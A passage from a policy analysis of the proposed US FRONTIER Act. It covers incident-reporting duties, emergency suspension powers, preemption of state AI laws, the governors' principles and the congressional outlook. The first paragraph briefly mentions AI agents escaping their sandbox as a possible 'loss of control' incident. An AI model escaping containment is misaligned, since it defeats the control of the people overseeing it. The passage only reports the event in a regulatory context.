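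The bill also fills the gap in the state laws on stolen models. Developers would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to report a loss of control, which might have included the escape of OpenAI's agents from their sandbox, depending on how regulators read the phrase.

The maximum penalty for a late report is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that hid an incident for two months after the deadline could therefore owe about $60 million. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and sue to enforce the federal rules. But they would have to wait if the federal attorney general sued over the same violation, and a weak federal settlement might end their case.

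The bill would restrain the federal government too. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model immediately in an emergency, but a first order would lapse after 45 days at most. Commerce would have to grant the developer's prompt request for a hearing, show the developer the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Longer orders would last 90 days at a time, and Commerce would have to publish them.

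Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick could have tried to avoid that limit by arguing that his letter was about foreign military intelligence. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a first order before a longer one replaced it, so an order as short as June's, which lasted 18 days, could end before a judge reviewed it.

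### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

The bill's ban on "new substantive obligations" covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their rules on users and minors, and control over their own purchases of AI. The ban is much narrower than the June draft's, but its wording leaves several problems.

The bill doesn't define "new". If the word means any obligation that federal law doesn't already contain, the bill could stop California from enforcing parts of SB 53. If it means obligations that a state adopts after the bill becomes law, SB 53 would survive and the bill would block only later state obligations. Fiefia's bill in Utah would be at risk under either reading.

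The bill's timing could leave a gap between state and federal rules. If it had become law on 1 January 2027 and judges had chosen the broader reading, the states would have had to stop enforcing their rules that day. Commerce would have had until 30 June to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and developers would not have owed a federal safety framework until 2028. Congress could easily avoid this by delaying the ban on state enforcement until the federal rules were working.

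The ban also covers more companies than the federal duties, which apply only to frontier developers. Under the ban, a developer is anyone who builds an AI model, even for its own use, so a robotaxi company that trains its own driving software would count. If California wrote a new rule on reporting the software's failures, the company could claim that the bill blocked the rule. The state would answer that it was regulating the company as an operator. It might well win, but after the Cruise affair it shouldn't have to defend such a rule in court.

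The three areas cover a requirement to publish a document, but they may not cover the strictest kind of state law, such as an outright ban on releasing models that can help with nerve agents. To challenge such a ban, a developer would have to argue that it was implicitly preempted because it upset the balance Congress had struck. Minnesota lost its radiation case on much the same argument, but the dispute lasted years.

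### From a single standard to a floor

When Trahan introduced the bill, she said it would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", according to Capitol Releases. Her co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Four months later, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan outlined a version that would let more protective state laws stand.

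Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The revision would set minimum duties for developers in every state and remove most of the doubt over "new" obligations. It would also drop the single standard that had attracted some of the bill's supporters.

Industry argues for one standard partly because of the number of state bills. Broadband Breakfast reported that the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that states might define AI products differently, and that small companies could leave states where compliance became too difficult. He said that "a harmonized national approach" was what mattered and that preemption was not an end in itself.

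Even in its original form, the FRONTIER Act would barely affect most of those 131 laws, because it covers only catastrophic risk. Schruers's best example of conflicting rules is age verification, which the bill expressly leaves to the states. Industry would need a far broader ban on state laws to get what it wants, and the Senate rejected a broad ban by 99 votes to 1. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July bill.

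### The governors' principles

The governors have proposed a division of their own. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, began forming a governors' group on AI after Trump met AI executives at the White House in September. Moore called the meeting a "billionaire boys club" and said governors could not "just sit on our hands" (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). The group's other leaders are Republicans Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah and Democrat Josh Stein of North Carolina.

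The governors published six principles on 22 November. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) says the association wanted to make state rules more consistent and to inform the incoming Congress. Under the plan, the federal government would deal with national and international risks as companies develop AI, and the states would protect their residents and govern how people use it. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the governors want independent safety reviews of advanced models, compulsory reports of serious incidents, and federal and state rules that don't duplicate or contradict each other.

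This is close to Frazier's distinction between development and use, although the governors want Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. Their support makes it harder to present federal leadership on frontier risk as a partisan idea or an attack on the states. But the principles don't settle difficult cases, such as a chatbot law that forces a company to retrain its model. The governors said only that they would judge any preemption by their association's existing principles of federalism.

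Townhall, a conservative site, mocked them for admitting they don't understand AI. A post it quotes says they were talking about government in general. If so, their admission counts against Washington too, and is a reason to pay for expertise before deciding who should have exclusive power.

### Congress since the midterm elections

Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass a bipartisan AI law before the end of the year. Townhall reported that he meant the Great American AI Act, and that major parts of it had cleared committees and were awaiting House floor votes. Congress had not passed such a law by the time of the December panel. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to two committees. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act if it doesn't pass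 by 3 January 2027.

Members of Congress have moved faster on related subjects. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Leaders of both parties in the House support including limits on chip exports in the annual defence bill. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help Congress respond quickly when an AI system fails.

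The FRONTIER Act will also compete with other proposals. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible. These proposals would need different kinds of federal expertise, and a law that relied on lawsuits might need very little.

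Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House alone, but they will usually need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto of a federal floor would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A law that protects stronger state rules would therefore need either many Republican votes or the signature of Trump, who ordered the Justice Department to challenge those rules.
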